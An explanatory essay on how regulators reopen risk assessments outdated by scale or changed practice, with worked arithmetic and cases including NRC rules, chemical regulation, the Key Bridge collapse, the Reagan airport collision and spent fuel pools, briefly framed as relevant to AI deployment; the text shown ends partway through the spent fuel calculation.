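# When scale or practice outdates a risk assessment: how safety regulators reopen the question, and how that could apply to AI deployment

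## What a risk assessment assumes, and how scale and practice outdate it

A risk assessment estimates how often a harmful event happens and how much harm it does. Safety regulators rely on these assessments when they let a company run a nuclear reactor, fly a new aircraft or open a chemical plant, and the approval can last for decades. The estimate holds for the equipment, scale of operation and working habits that the analysts studied. All of these can change after the approval, and someone then has to check whether the estimate still holds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has run a formal program for this since the late 1970s. Developers of AI models face a newer version of the problem, because they test a model before release and its use then grows and changes.

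### Risk in words and symbols

According to the NRC's public guide *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency traditionally asked what can go wrong and what the consequences would be. It now also asks how likely the accident is. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses the same three questions to define risk as the full list of scenarios the analyst can think of, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage.

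To get a single figure out of the list, an analyst multiplies the frequency of each scenario by its harm and adds up the products:

risk per unit per year = f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … + fₖxₖ

Here f is the number of times a year that a scenario happens at one unit, such as a reactor or an aircraft, x is the harm it does each time, and k is the number of scenarios on the list. Nuclear analysts count exposure in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) and often count harm in person-rem, the total radiation dose across everyone exposed. An accident that happens once in 100,000 reactor-years and exposes the public to 5 million person-rem therefore contributes 50 person-rem per reactor-year.

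That figure describes one reactor in one year. The harm to expect from a whole industry depends also on how many units there are and how long they run:

total risk = N × T × (f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + … + fₖxₖ)

where N is the number of units and T the years of operation each has left. The NRC's *Appendix G*, the agency's account of how it has handled safety issues since the 1970s, uses the same N and T to work out what a proposed fix would achieve across all the affected plants. N can decide the outcome by itself. The NRC's *Appendix C* lists the thresholds that the agency used until 1993, and an issue got the top priority if it pushed the estimated frequency of a large core melt above 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year at a single reactor, or above 5 in 10,000 per year for all affected reactors together. A flaw that brings one reactor to six-tenths of the single-reactor limit passes that test. The same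 flaw at 100 reactors breaks the limit for the total.

Kaplan and Garrick thought defining risk as probability times consequence was misleading, because a rare disaster and a frequent mishap can have the same product. One accident in 1,000 years that injures 1,000 people scores the same as one injury every year, though few people would call those the same risk. They wanted decision-makers to see the whole curve of damage against likelihood. The objection is sound, but a regulator with hundreds of unlike problems needs some common scale. The NRC multiplied probability by consequence to get rough figures for comparing issues, and warned that these figures did not necessarily measure the absolute risk of any one issue.

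### Study conditions

Analysts estimate every f and x in the sum for an assumed scale, set of equipment and operating practice. These are the study conditions, and the result is unproven outside them.

The standard dose calculation that the NRC used for ranking issues relied on very specific conditions of this kind. Analysts counted the dose to people within 50 miles of the plant. They assumed 340 people per square mile beyond a half-mile exclusion zone, based on a 1979 projection for the year 2000, and used weather data from a station at Moline, Illinois. They also assumed that nobody evacuated or ate contaminated food. For T, they used the years remaining on an original 40-year licence. These are sensible defaults, but any of them can stop being true at a particular plant even if nobody there does anything wrong.

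Those assumptions are at least written down. Others are harder to find, because analysts tend to record what they varied and leave out what everyone at the time took for granted, such as that tanks stand well apart or that the night shift has its full crew. People may notice an assumption of that kind only when it fails.

### Three ways an assessment goes out of date

In an invented example with round numbers, a regulator approves 20 solvent depots, each with an operating life of 25 years. The analysts list two scenarios. A leak during a delivery happens once in 100 depot-years and injures 2 people. A tank fire happens once in 10,000 depot-years and injures 100. Leaks contribute 0.02 injuries per depot-year and fires 0.01, for a total of 0.03. Twenty depots over 25 years come to 500 depot-years, so the analysts predict 15 injuries.

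**More exposure at the same rate.** Suppose the trade grows to 60 depots, each a copy of the original in design, stock and surroundings. No single depot is more dangerous than before, but the industry now accumulates 1,500 depot-years, so the expected total rises to 45 injuries. This correction requires only the old study and a count of depots.

Running units for more years adds risk much as running more units does. American reactors started with 40-year licences, and when renewal for another 20 years became possible, the NRC told its staff to consider how the added operation would affect the risk of each issue. Multiplying the yearly risk by the longer period is correct only if an old plant fails no more often than a young one. Multiplying the risk per unit by a larger number of units is correct only if the new units resemble the old ones, including in how many people live nearby. If either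 condition fails, the risk per unit has changed too, and multiplication is not enough.

Growth can make each event more harmful or make events more frequent. Suppose there are still 20 depots, but the operators install tanks twice the size and take deliveries twice as often. Leaks double to one in 50 depot-years. A fire in one of the larger tanks reaches the houses beyond the fence and injures 400 people instead of 100. Leaks and fires now contribute 0.04 each, and the total comes to 40 injuries. Someone who doubled the old total because stock and deliveries had both doubled would get 30. That estimate is too low because the fire's reach did not grow in proportion to the stock, which only a new study of large fires could have shown.

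Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India, which released a cloud of methyl isocyanate in 1984. The operating manual required staff to keep the tanks no more than half full and the chemical refrigerated. Under pressure to cut costs, the plant followed neither rule. With the refrigeration unit off, somebody raised the temperature alarm's threshold to allow for the warmer tanks, so the alarm could no longer give early warning. The plant also reduced maintenance and left critical posts empty when people called in sick. Fuller tanks raise the harm of a release and poorer maintenance raises its frequency, so an estimate that assumed staff followed the manual would have been wrong about both f and x. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that most major accidents follow a drift of this kind,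 as organisations relax their safeguards under competing pressures.

**A scenario that could not happen before.** In the last variant, the 20 depots keep their original tanks and deliveries, but the operators move the tanks close together to free some land. A fire that would once have burned out at one tank can now spread across the whole site. If this happens once in 20,000 depot-years and injures 2,000 people, it adds 0.10 injuries per depot-year, more than three times the combined figure for everything on the old list, and the total becomes 65. The old study correctly left out spreading fires because they could not happen with the original layout, so it has no figure for them that could be scaled up.

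| Invented example | Depot-years | Injuries per depot-year | Expected injuries | Can the old total be scaled up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 500 | 0.03 | 15 | – |
| Three times as many depots | 1,500 | 0.03 | 45 | Yes, by 3 |
| Larger tanks, more deliveries | 500 | 0.08 | 40 | No, needs new estimates of f and x |
| Tanks close together | 500 | 0.13 | 65 | No, needs a new scenario |

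The changes can also happen together. Sixty depots with larger tanks, more deliveries and tighter spacing give 1,500 × 0.18, or 270 injuries, eighteen times the approved figure. This is probably still too low, because the estimate for a spreading fire comes from a site with the smaller tanks.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large assessment of American reactors, complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by proposing to add an entry labelled "other" and to estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing of the kind had happened in all the years of operation so far. This is reasonable while practice stays the same, but it helps much less once practice has changed, because those years without such an event accumulated under the old conditions. For example, twenty years without a spreading fire at depots with well-spaced tanks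 provide almost no evidence about depots where the tanks stand side by side.

### Wrong from the start, or overtaken

Some risk assessments fail even though nothing has changed since they were made. A Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) that draws on Leveson's work divides the failed assumptions behind accidents into those that were originally incorrect and those that became incorrect over time. The test for a risk assessment is whether its result holds when the study's original conditions are restored. If it doesn't, the study was wrong from the start. If it does, but those conditions no longer exist in practice, the study has become outdated.

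Boeing's estimate for the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner appears to have been wrong from the start. Leveson reports that the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, and that two events occurred in the first 52,000 hours. At the assumed rate, about 0.005 events would be expected in that time. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Still, changed practice is a poor explanation for the discrepancy, because the aircraft was new and its operators had had little time to drift into bad habits.

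The distinction affects what a regulator checks next. An error of method casts doubt on every other study that used the method, including studies of plants where nothing has changed, while an overtaken study casts doubt only on the facilities that adopted the new practice. Reviewers are also not to blame for an overtaken study, since even a careful reviewer could not have caught the problem on the day of approval. Better initial review would therefore not prevent it, so somebody has to keep monitoring after the approval.

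Many real cases involve both a change in practice and new knowledge. The NRC's *Issue 82* records that spent fuel pools at American reactors came up for review because operators had begun to store the fuel more densely and because experiments suggested that fire could spread between fuel assemblies. New knowledge of this kind changes a risk estimate even when the plant stays the same. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to put his hand in his mailbox, because he did not know that someone had left a rattlesnake there.

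A recalculated risk figure can also be unreliable. Leveson points out that very little scientific evidence validates probabilistic risk assessment for complex systems that involve people and software, and that separate groups assessing the same system have arrived at widely different frequencies. A second study can also miss what the first one missed. These limitations are a reason to trust the new figure more for ranking problems than for declaring a plant safe.

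### Why a regulator might look again, and why it might not

A risk assessment can become outdated without anyone noticing, and the operators, who are best placed to notice, often have the least to gain from doing so. Without a trigger, a review therefore depends on someone's initiative. A trigger is a rule or event that obliges someone to check whether an earlier assessment still holds, such as a fixed review date or a reported accident.

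When the same doubt applies to several plants, the regulator can deal with it once for all of them. The NRC uses the term "generic issue" for a shared safety concern that may call for a new or changed requirement. Its directive, *Generic Issues Program* (2015), requires that the issue apply to at least two facilities or licence holders and that a new or revised regulation, policy or guidance document be able to resolve it.

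The case for reopening an approval is that the regulator exists to protect the public and gave its permission based on a risk estimate that may no longer be accurate. Congress added a legal duty in 1977, when it required the NRC to plan for analyzing unresolved safety issues at reactors and to act on them where necessary.

There are also several arguments against reopening approvals. Companies build plants expecting the approved design to stay approved, and if regulators revise approvals freely, nobody can plan an investment that takes decades to pay back. A design fix that costs little before construction can become, in the NRC's words, "extremely expensive and problematical" at an operating plant. The agency estimated that replacement power for one day of shutdown would cost $300,000 in 1982 dollars. Modifications can also introduce hazards that nobody has identified. Staff time is limited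 too, since the NRC processed about 836 generic issues between 1983 and 1999, and time spent on trivial issues left less for serious ones.

The NRC imposes changes that a plant needs for adequate protection of the public regardless of cost, but it must justify improvements beyond that level by analysis. Delay makes these improvements harder to justify, because each year of waiting leaves one less year of operation in which the fix could prevent harm, while its price stays the same or rises. A regulator that puts off an awkward question may later find that a fix is no longer worth its cost solely because of the delay.

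Reopening an assessment involves five steps. Someone first notices that the conditions the study assumed no longer hold, and analysts then recalculate the risk for current conditions. Next, the regulator ranks the issue against all the others competing for staff time and screens it against fixed criteria for entry to the program. The NRC ranked its issues from 1983 and replaced ranking with screening in June 1999. Finally, the regulator decides whether to require anything new, and a documented decision to require nothing also closes the issue.

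## What prompts a regulator to look again

Regulators can require operators to test each planned change, require a new assessment for a new use or a larger volume, set a date for review, respond to accidents and research, or rule that an old study never covered the present case.

### Changes the operator makes

Companies that run American reactors modify their plants constantly, and the NRC cannot review every change. A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, therefore leaves the company to decide which changes need the agency's approval. The company checks each change against the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment, the procedures and the accident calculations behind the licence. The report includes the actions that staff are assumed to take in an accident and how quickly, so it comes close to a written list of the conditions under which the plant's safety was studied.

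The government's online edition of the rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, sets out when an operator must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead. One is necessary if the change affects the technical specifications in the licence, or if it would do any of eight things:

- raise the frequency of an accident in the report more than minimally;
- raise the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions more than minimally;
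- worsen the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally;
- worsen the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally;
- create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
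- depart from the calculation method on which the report relies.

The first four criteria concern the frequency and consequence terms of the risk sum (f and x), and the next two concern scenarios missing from the list. The last two stop an operator from moving a safety limit or switching to a less conservative method to get a better answer. If a change meets none of the eight, the operator can make it at once. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary, and send the NRC a brief description of such changes at least every 24 months.

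This test has the great advantage of coming before the change. But operators judge their own cases, and the NRC may not read a summary until two years later. The test also applies only to changes that somebody proposes. Under a rule like this, raising the alarm threshold at Bhopal would have counted as a change of procedure. But nobody proposes leaving posts empty when people call in sick, so there is no proposal to evaluate. The test also misses changes made by other people, such as a town growing up around a reactor, because they don't modify the reactor itself.

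Many small changes pose another problem. Until 1999 an operator needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". An NRC staff paper (1999) proposed dropping that term and letting operators make changes without approval if they increased risk only minimally. The staff counted an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit, and if the result stayed within the agency's review guideline for that accident. Staff and industry accepted the 10 percent figure, but the NRC's advisory committee objected that it lacked sufficient justification. The committee also pressed for a fuller explanation of how to manage incremental changes.

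The arithmetic supports the committee. Each change that uses its full allowance leaves nine-tenths of the gap, so after n such changes the remaining margin is

remaining margin = 0.9ⁿ × original margin

Seven changes leave less than half of the original margin between the dose and the limit, and 22 leave less than a tenth, unless the review guideline stops the series sooner. The dose never passes the limit, but most of the margin that made regulators comfortable approving the plant is gone. The text of the rule sets no equivalent limit on accident frequency. If an operator treated every 10 percent rise as minimal, eight in a row would more than double the frequency of an accident.

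The rule makes this possible because it counts earlier changes as part of the safety analysis report, so each new change is compared with a baseline that has already moved. Comparing the plant with its original licence as well would show the total change. But it would also require more amendments for changes that are trivial on their own, which the "minimal" category is meant to prevent.

### Limits on use and volume

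Chemicals law has to deal with growth more directly, because a substance that is harmless in a few laboratories may not be harmless in every kitchen. Section 5 of the US Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designate a "significant new use" of a chemical. The agency must consider all relevant factors, and the Act names four of them:

- the projected volume of manufacturing and processing;
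- how far the use changes the type or form of exposure of people or the environment;
- how far it increases the magnitude and duration of that exposure;
- the manner in which companies can reasonably be expected to make, process, distribute and dispose of the substance.

The EPA then writes a rule for the particular substance that turns these factors into conditions a company can check, such as exceeding a set annual production volume, selling the substance in consumer products, or having workers handle it without a respirator. A company that plans to do any of these must notify the agency at least 90 days beforehand and wait for its decision. The EPA can allow, restrict or prohibit the use.

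This is an attractive model for catching outdated assessments because the agency writes down the conditions under which it was satisfied, and a departure from them triggers a new review before anyone is exposed. Its weakness is that the EPA has to write the rule first. A substance without a rule can grow from a niche product into a commodity without any notice to the agency under this section. The rule also covers only new uses. The EPA does not treat a use as new if it is already under way when the agency proposes the rule, so a practice that spreads before then is not covered.

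The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, sets volume thresholds in advance for nearly all substances. A company must register a substance once it makes or imports one tonne of it a year, and must provide more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Registration with basic data on the substance's properties |
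| 10 to 100 | A chemical safety assessment, and normally a 28-day toxicity study |
| 100 to 1,000 | Normally a 90-day toxicity study and longer-term tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 or more | Further long-term tests, which can include a cancer study |

A company can apply this trigger without estimating a risk, because it knows its own tonnage. When its tonnage reaches the next band, the company must tell the European Chemicals Agency what further information it needs to supply. REACH has a separate provision for changes in practice. For hazardous substances in the higher bands, the supplier's safety assessment includes "exposure scenarios", which describe the working conditions and precautions under which a use is safe. A customer that works outside these scenarios generally has to assess its own use.

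Tonnage can be a poor proxy for exposure, though. A hundred tonnes sealed inside factory equipment may expose fewer people than five tonnes in a spray. The bands also apply to each company separately. Twenty importers with nine tonnes each bring in 180 tonnes, but none of them has to do the safety assessment required of a single importer with 10 tonnes. Authorities can consider combined tonnage when they choose substances for closer evaluation, but the combined volume doesn't automatically trigger a review.

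### Review by the calendar

A fixed review date prompts a regulator to look again even if nobody has noticed a change. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that publishes nuclear safety guidance, recommends that operators carry out a periodic safety review of each nuclear plant every ten years. European Union law requires a review at least that often. The operator compares the plant as it now stands with current standards and practice, and the regulator examines the findings and decides which improvements it wants.

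The IAEA guide divides the review into 14 safety factors, including the plant's design, ageing, hazards, procedures, staffing and safety culture, and lessons from research and from accidents elsewhere. The threshold is therefore a whole set of current standards, and any gap between them and the plant is either fixed or justified in writing.

A review every ten years is the best available way to deal with many small changes, because the reviewers look at the plant with all its modifications in place. They can also notice changes around the plant, such as a town that has grown or a river that floods more often. But a change in the second year can go unexamined for eight more, which is a long time in a fast-growing industry. A large review is expensive and can become a formality, particularly if the last one found little. Reviewers also find only what the review's list of topics leads them to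 examine.

The United States has not adopted the ten-year review. The NRC relies on continuous inspection, tests such as 50.59 and individual new requirements. Its main fixed date is when a licence expires.

### Accidents, near misses and new research

An accident is the hardest trigger to ignore, and it can expose the same hazard at other sites. In May 1980 the bulk carrier *Summit Venture* struck the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents and can recommend changes but not require them, asked the Federal Highway Administration to develop standards for protecting bridge piers. According to NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), eleven states and the highway agency funded a research project in 1988, and in 1991 AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, published a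 method for calculating how likely a ship is to bring down a bridge.

The method came eleven years after the accident. Federal rules later required designers of new bridges on the national highway system to use it. AASHTO could only recommend that owners of existing bridges do the calculation, and the highway agency could not require it, because its authority to demand assessments of existing bridges covers only the weight of traffic they can carry.

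Near misses can warn of the same dangers as fatal accidents, without the deaths, and they happen more often. Using them takes more organisation, because someone has to define what counts as a near miss, collect the reports, compare their number with the amount of traffic and decide how many are too many. American air traffic controllers must report certain events, such as two aircraft coming closer than the rules permit, while other reporting schemes are voluntary. If no number of reports obliges anyone to act, they can pile up without leading to a review.

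Research can prompt a review even when nothing has gone wrong, as experiments on fire spreading between fuel assemblies did for spent fuel pools. The NRC takes up such findings through its generic issues program when they may affect several plants. Research also has no natural threshold for triggering a review. A published result can go unused for years because no operator has a duty to read it, and the people best able to pay for the next experiment may not want it done.

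### A ruling that the study does not cover the case

The last trigger is the question of whether an existing study ever covered the case to which someone now wants to apply it. Anyone who can read the study can ask this without new data.

US law requires the NRC to examine the environmental effects of renewing a reactor's licence. Many effects are similar at every site, so the agency covered them in one generic environmental impact statement, which it revised in 2013. Each application then needed new work only on local issues. Operators later began applying for a second renewal, which extends a reactor's operating life from 60 to 80 years. The NRC relied on the same statement for these applications, and its commissioners approved that practice in 2020.

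Four groups, including Beyond Nuclear and Friends of the Earth, petitioned against the decision, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC ruling revises subsequent licence renewal process*. On 24 February 2022 the commissioners reversed it in three orders. Two concerned individual plants that already held second renewals, Turkey Point in Florida and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The third, the NRC's *CLI-22-03 Memorandum and Order* (2022), gave directions for every open case. The commissioners held that the 2013 study had not considered operation during a second renewal, so the environmental reviews that relied on it were incomplete. They would issue no more second renewals until the staff had completed an adequate review for each application.

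The orders affected 11 reactors at five plants: Turkey Point, Peach Bottom, Oconee, Point Beach and North Anna. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *NRC ordered new environmental reviews for subsequent license renewals*, the orders reversed renewals that four of those reactors had already received. None had to shut down, because all had years left on their existing licences. Safety reviews continued, and only the environmental part had to be redone.

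Applicants could wait for the NRC to extend the generic study or submit an analysis of their own site. The NRC's commissioners gave the staff 30 days to produce a plan for extending the study, but the remaining steps took longer. According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, the agency published the revised study and the accompanying rule on 6 August 2024, and the operators of Peach Bottom and Point Beach asked it to resume their reviews that month. The NRC finished the Point Beach environmental statement in August 2025 and issued the renewed licences on 29 September, almost five years after the application. The next day it restored the later expiry dates at Peach Bottom.

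World Nuclear News called the reversal a legal, procedural decision about the wording of documents, which is fair but incomplete. The commissioners had not found that a second renewal would do more harm than the first, and both plants ended up with the permission they had wanted. But twenty more years of operation is a change in T, one of the plainest study conditions, and the agency had never examined those years, so it could not say that they made no difference.

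A scope ruling requires a study that states what it covers and someone with the right to challenge its use. The ruling can come late and harm people who relied on what the regulator said earlier. The commissioners reached opposite conclusions about the same study in 2020 and 2022, so the answer to even a question about wording is not always predictable.

### The Key Bridge

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in March 1977. Its designers worked to a 1969 standard that did not mention ship collisions, but they still added four round concrete barriers, called dolphins, and fenders of crushable concrete and timber around the two main piers. In 1980 the *Blue Nagoya*, a 390-foot container ship, lost its steering about 600 yards away and hit one of those piers. The fender stopped the ship but was destroyed, and the pier suffered only minor surface damage. Repair crews rebuilt the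 fender to its original specification.

On 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power, missed all four dolphins and struck the same pier. The bridge collapsed, and six members of a road crew died. The *Dali* was 984 feet long and weighed about ten times as much as the *Blue Nagoya*. Ships calling at Baltimore had become far larger and more numerous since 1977, partly because of the 2016 expansion of the Panama Canal. In 2023 ocean-going ships made 3,775 passages under the bridge.

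After the collapse, the NTSB applied the AASHTO method, which gives the annual frequency of collapse as

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

N is the number of ships a year of a given type, size and load, and PA is the probability that one goes off course. PG is the probability that a ship off course hits the pier, and PC is the probability that the hit brings the bridge down. PF adjusts for anything that shields the pier. Engineers multiply these five terms for each pier and class of ship, then add up the results. Busier traffic raises N and heavier ships raise PC, so an owner who scaled an old estimate only by the number of ships would have underestimated the risk.

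The total was 0.002921 a year, or about one collapse in 340 years, and almost all of it came from the two main piers. AASHTO's threshold for a bridge of critical importance is 0.0001, or one in 10,000 years, so the Key Bridge's risk was 29 times the threshold. The bridge would also have failed the looser limit of 0.001 for ordinary bridges.

The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had never done the calculation and was not required to. FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse, warns dozens of other bridges* reports that Governor Wes Moore defended the authority by saying the bridge had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years. The NTSB does not dispute that the bridge was in good repair. Inspectors rated its condition satisfactory in 2021 and 2023 and found the pier protection in place and working. But they were checking whether the bridge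 still matched its design, and ships had become larger than that design allowed for.

It is harder to say how much they had outgrown it. The NTSB's calculation uses recent traffic, so it does not separate the risk that growth added from the risk that already existed in 1977. The main piers always stood close to a narrow channel, and the dolphins never covered every line of approach. This case may therefore belong partly with those where the assessment was wrong from the start, although here none was made at the start.

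The NTSB also looked for other bridges in the same position. Working with the highway agency and the states, it started with 176 bridges over waterways used by ocean-going ships and added those of the US Army Corps of Engineers. It kept bridges that opened before 1996, had piers in the water, were high enough for large ships and had at least 100 such ships pass each year. Of the 72 that remained, only four had been recently assessed by their owners. In March 2025 the NTSB urged the 30 owners of the other 68 to calculate the risk and, if it was above the threshold, to draw up a plan to reduce it. The 68 include the new Sunshine Skyway, which replaced the bridge whose collapse had led to the method.

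### The collision near Reagan airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was approaching runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a path along the river that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) charted with a ceiling of 200 feet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter over the eastern shore would have had about 75 feet of clearance below a jet on the normal glide path, and less further out over the water, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

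The NTSB found that rising traffic, airline schedules and a changing mix of aircraft regularly strained the control tower and wore down safety margins. Controllers increasingly relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the jets. Traffic growth did not cause the 75-foot gap, which would have been just as narrow at a quiet airport. Use of runway 33 fell relative to the main runway, from about 7.4 percent of landings from the south in 2018 to 6.6 percent in 2024.

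Records of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport were plentiful, but different organisations held them. The FAA, which sponsors a program where airlines and others pool their safety records, could see most of them.

| Record | Period | Encounters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-based risk data | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 ft vertically, of which 85 were within 1,500 ft and 200 ft | FAA, data-sharing program |
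| FAA flight-track system | Jan 2018 – Feb 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 ft and 348 within 500 ft, on two helicopter routes | FAA air traffic organisation |
| Airliners' flight recorders | 2021 – 2024 | 5,328 cockpit traffic warnings and 78 automatic instructions to climb or descend | Airlines, data-sharing program |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 close calls | Airlines, data-sharing program |
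| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 close calls | FAA, data-sharing program |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | None | Army |

Military flights made up 79 percent of the helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision, yet the Army had the least safety data. It did not monitor flight data from its Black Hawks for safety, and its pilots had filed no reports about the area. FAA tracks show that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025 exceeded the height limit at least once. The airline had most of its pilots' reports but had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. Nobody routinely counted the close encounters recorded in the FAA's two position-tracking systems. Price (2026), the head of the NTSB's data group, noted in the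 presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and that the first estimates the investigators received conflicted with later ones.

Controllers had noticed the danger without the statistics and raised concerns repeatedly. An informal working group at the tower proposed changes to Route 4, but the FAA did not adopt them. The agency told investigators that it begins its formal risk process in response to a change to the airspace system or an existing safety issue. Gradual growth in traffic can easily count as neither until someone declares it a safety issue.

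### Which trigger would have worked

A rule like 50.59 would not have helped at Baltimore, because shipping companies, ports and a foreign canal authority made the changes, not the bridge's owner. A volume limit is a better candidate. If the state had recorded in 1977 the largest ship that the bridge's fenders could stop, and promised a new study once ships exceeded that size, harbour records would have triggered the review decades before the *Dali* hit the bridge. A ten-year review would also have worked, provided that reviewers had to use current traffic. That requirement matters because the regular inspections took place on schedule but did not examine the risk from current ship traffic.

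The *Blue Nagoya* strike was easy to read as good news because the fender had worked. Someone could have learned from it that the bridge was in danger only by asking what a ship ten times heavier would do, and ships that heavy were not yet calling at Baltimore in 1980.

The encounter counts near Reagan airport could have prompted a review, but they were hard to interpret. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that the FAA could have used the data "any time", as FlightGlobal reported, and called the failure to act "stronger than an oversight". The 15,214 encounters came from 944,179 airline operations, however, and the radar data do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight and were flying as the rules allowed. The 85 closest passes amount to roughly one in 11,000 operations. An analyst in 2023 would have needed to know whether that rate was unusual, and one available comparison wrongly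 suggested that it was not. Automatic instructions to climb or descend were less common near Reagan, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights, than the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. This measure was weakest where the two paths crossed, because the equipment does not issue these instructions close to the ground.

Hindsight therefore makes the encounter counts look like a clearer warning than they were, because the accident showed which airport, pair of routes and cut-off to pick from a very large set of records. A fair test of a trigger must consider how many other places it would have flagged and whether anyone would have had the resources to investigate them all.

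A person could have worked out the 75-foot separation from the chart and the glide path in any year, without a single report. FAA orders already required an annual review of the helicopter route charts, but the agency could not produce a record of any for Washington. The NTSB concludes that such reviews would have been an opportunity to identify the risk. Under the order, however, reviewers checked whether a chart was accurate and still useful, so a conscientious official could have completed the review every year and passed Route 4 each time. One of the order's criteria for designing routes concerned turbulence from large aircraft, yet the FAA maintained that the routes were never meant to keep helicopters and airliners apart. Three pilots from the Army battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the ceiling did keep them clear of the jets. Asking what the ceiling had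 been approved for would have exposed the mismatch, because the pilots were relying on it for a purpose nobody had approved.

The bridge calculation is the example least open to the charge of hindsight. AASHTO published the method and recommended it for older bridges 33 years before the collapse, and the threshold the NTSB applied came from AASHTO's 2009 guide, so nobody chose the threshold to fit the accident. The calculation is also selective enough to be useful. The Mackinac Bridge Authority's *Report confirms Mackinac Bridge below threshold risk of collapse* announced that the Michigan bridge, one of the 68, had passed.

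Even so, Maryland would have had to weigh a result of one collapse in 340 years against many other demands on its budget. Stronger pier protection takes years to design and build, and the NTSB says only that the state would have known about the risk and could have looked for ways to reduce it. The remedy at Reagan airport was quicker. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, just over six weeks after the collision.

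## Recalculating and ranking a reopened issue: spent fuel pools in 1983

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat and radiation after it leaves the reactor, so operators store it under water in a deep pool at the plant. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated that the risk from accidents in these pools was orders of magnitude below that of the reactor core. In August 1983 an NRC official proposed looking at the question again, and by December the staff had a new estimate and a priority ranking. The estimate and ranking took only about a dozen steps of simple arithmetic, so it is easy to check which steps mattered.

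### Why the 1975 answer no longer held

The 1975 analysts had good reasons for their result, and the NRC listed them when it reopened the question. The water in a pool is at atmospheric pressure, no pipe can drain the pool, and the fuel gives off little heat. The fuel cannot sustain a chain reaction, and no disturbance expected in ordinary operation would start one or interrupt the cooling.

All of this was still true in 1983. But operators were now storing spent fuel instead of sending it for reprocessing, and they had installed high-density racks to make room for it. A pool with these racks could typically hold about five times as much fuel as the reactor core. It contained more radioactive material, and its cooling system had more heat to remove. The racks also left less space between fuel assemblies, the bundles of metal-clad rods that contain the uranium.

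Laboratory studies had meanwhile suggested that fire could spread from one assembly to the next if the fuel was exposed to air. *Consequence Assessment from Zirconium Fire* (2000), a later NRC staff appendix, explains how such a fire starts. Without water, the fuel heats up until its zirconium-alloy cladding begins to oxidise. Oxidation gives off heat, which raises the temperature further until the fuel releases radioactive material. Spent fuel produces less heat than fuel in an operating reactor, so this process takes much longer than in some reactor accidents.

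In a drained pool, fuel from the two most recent refuellings would still be hot enough to melt, while air alone could cool fuel stored for about three years. The staff thought that in dense racks the burning cladding would probably ignite most or all of the older fuel. The fire would probably run short of oxygen at the bottom of a pit, and the hot zirconium cladding would then take oxygen from the uranium dioxide, releasing about as much radioactive material as melting would. Pools are almost always outside the reactor's primary containment, so more of the release could reach the open air.

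Dense racks put the assemblies close together, and the experiments suggested what could happen when they were close. The NRC described this combination as an accident scenario that nobody had previously considered. As with the solvent tanks that operators moved close together, the old study had no figure for the new scenario that could be scaled up.

The agency called the matter Issue 82, "Beyond Design Basis Accidents in Spent Fuel Pools". For the follow-up research, *Study of Beyond Design Basis Accidents in Spent Fuel Pools* (Sailor and Perkins, 1985) defined these as accidents in which the pool loses its water and the cladding then fails on a massive scale.

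### How often a pool could lose its water

American pools were broadly alike except in their elevation. At pressurised-water reactors the pool is generally below ground level, often on bedrock, so even a hole in the bottom would not drain it quickly. At boiling-water reactors it is well above ground. The staff based their estimate on a boiling-water reactor because its pool was somewhat more vulnerable.

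They began with a loss of cooling. The pool had two cooling trains, each with a pump and a heat exchanger, and WASH-1400 had estimated that one of them would fail once in ten reactor-years. The staff assumed a 5 percent chance that the same cause would disable the second train and a 1.5 percent chance that it would fail independently. For about 30 percent of the time, mostly after a refuelling, the pool needed both trains, so the second could not serve as a spare. Together these come to 36.5 percent:

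0.1 × 0.365 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻² per reactor-year

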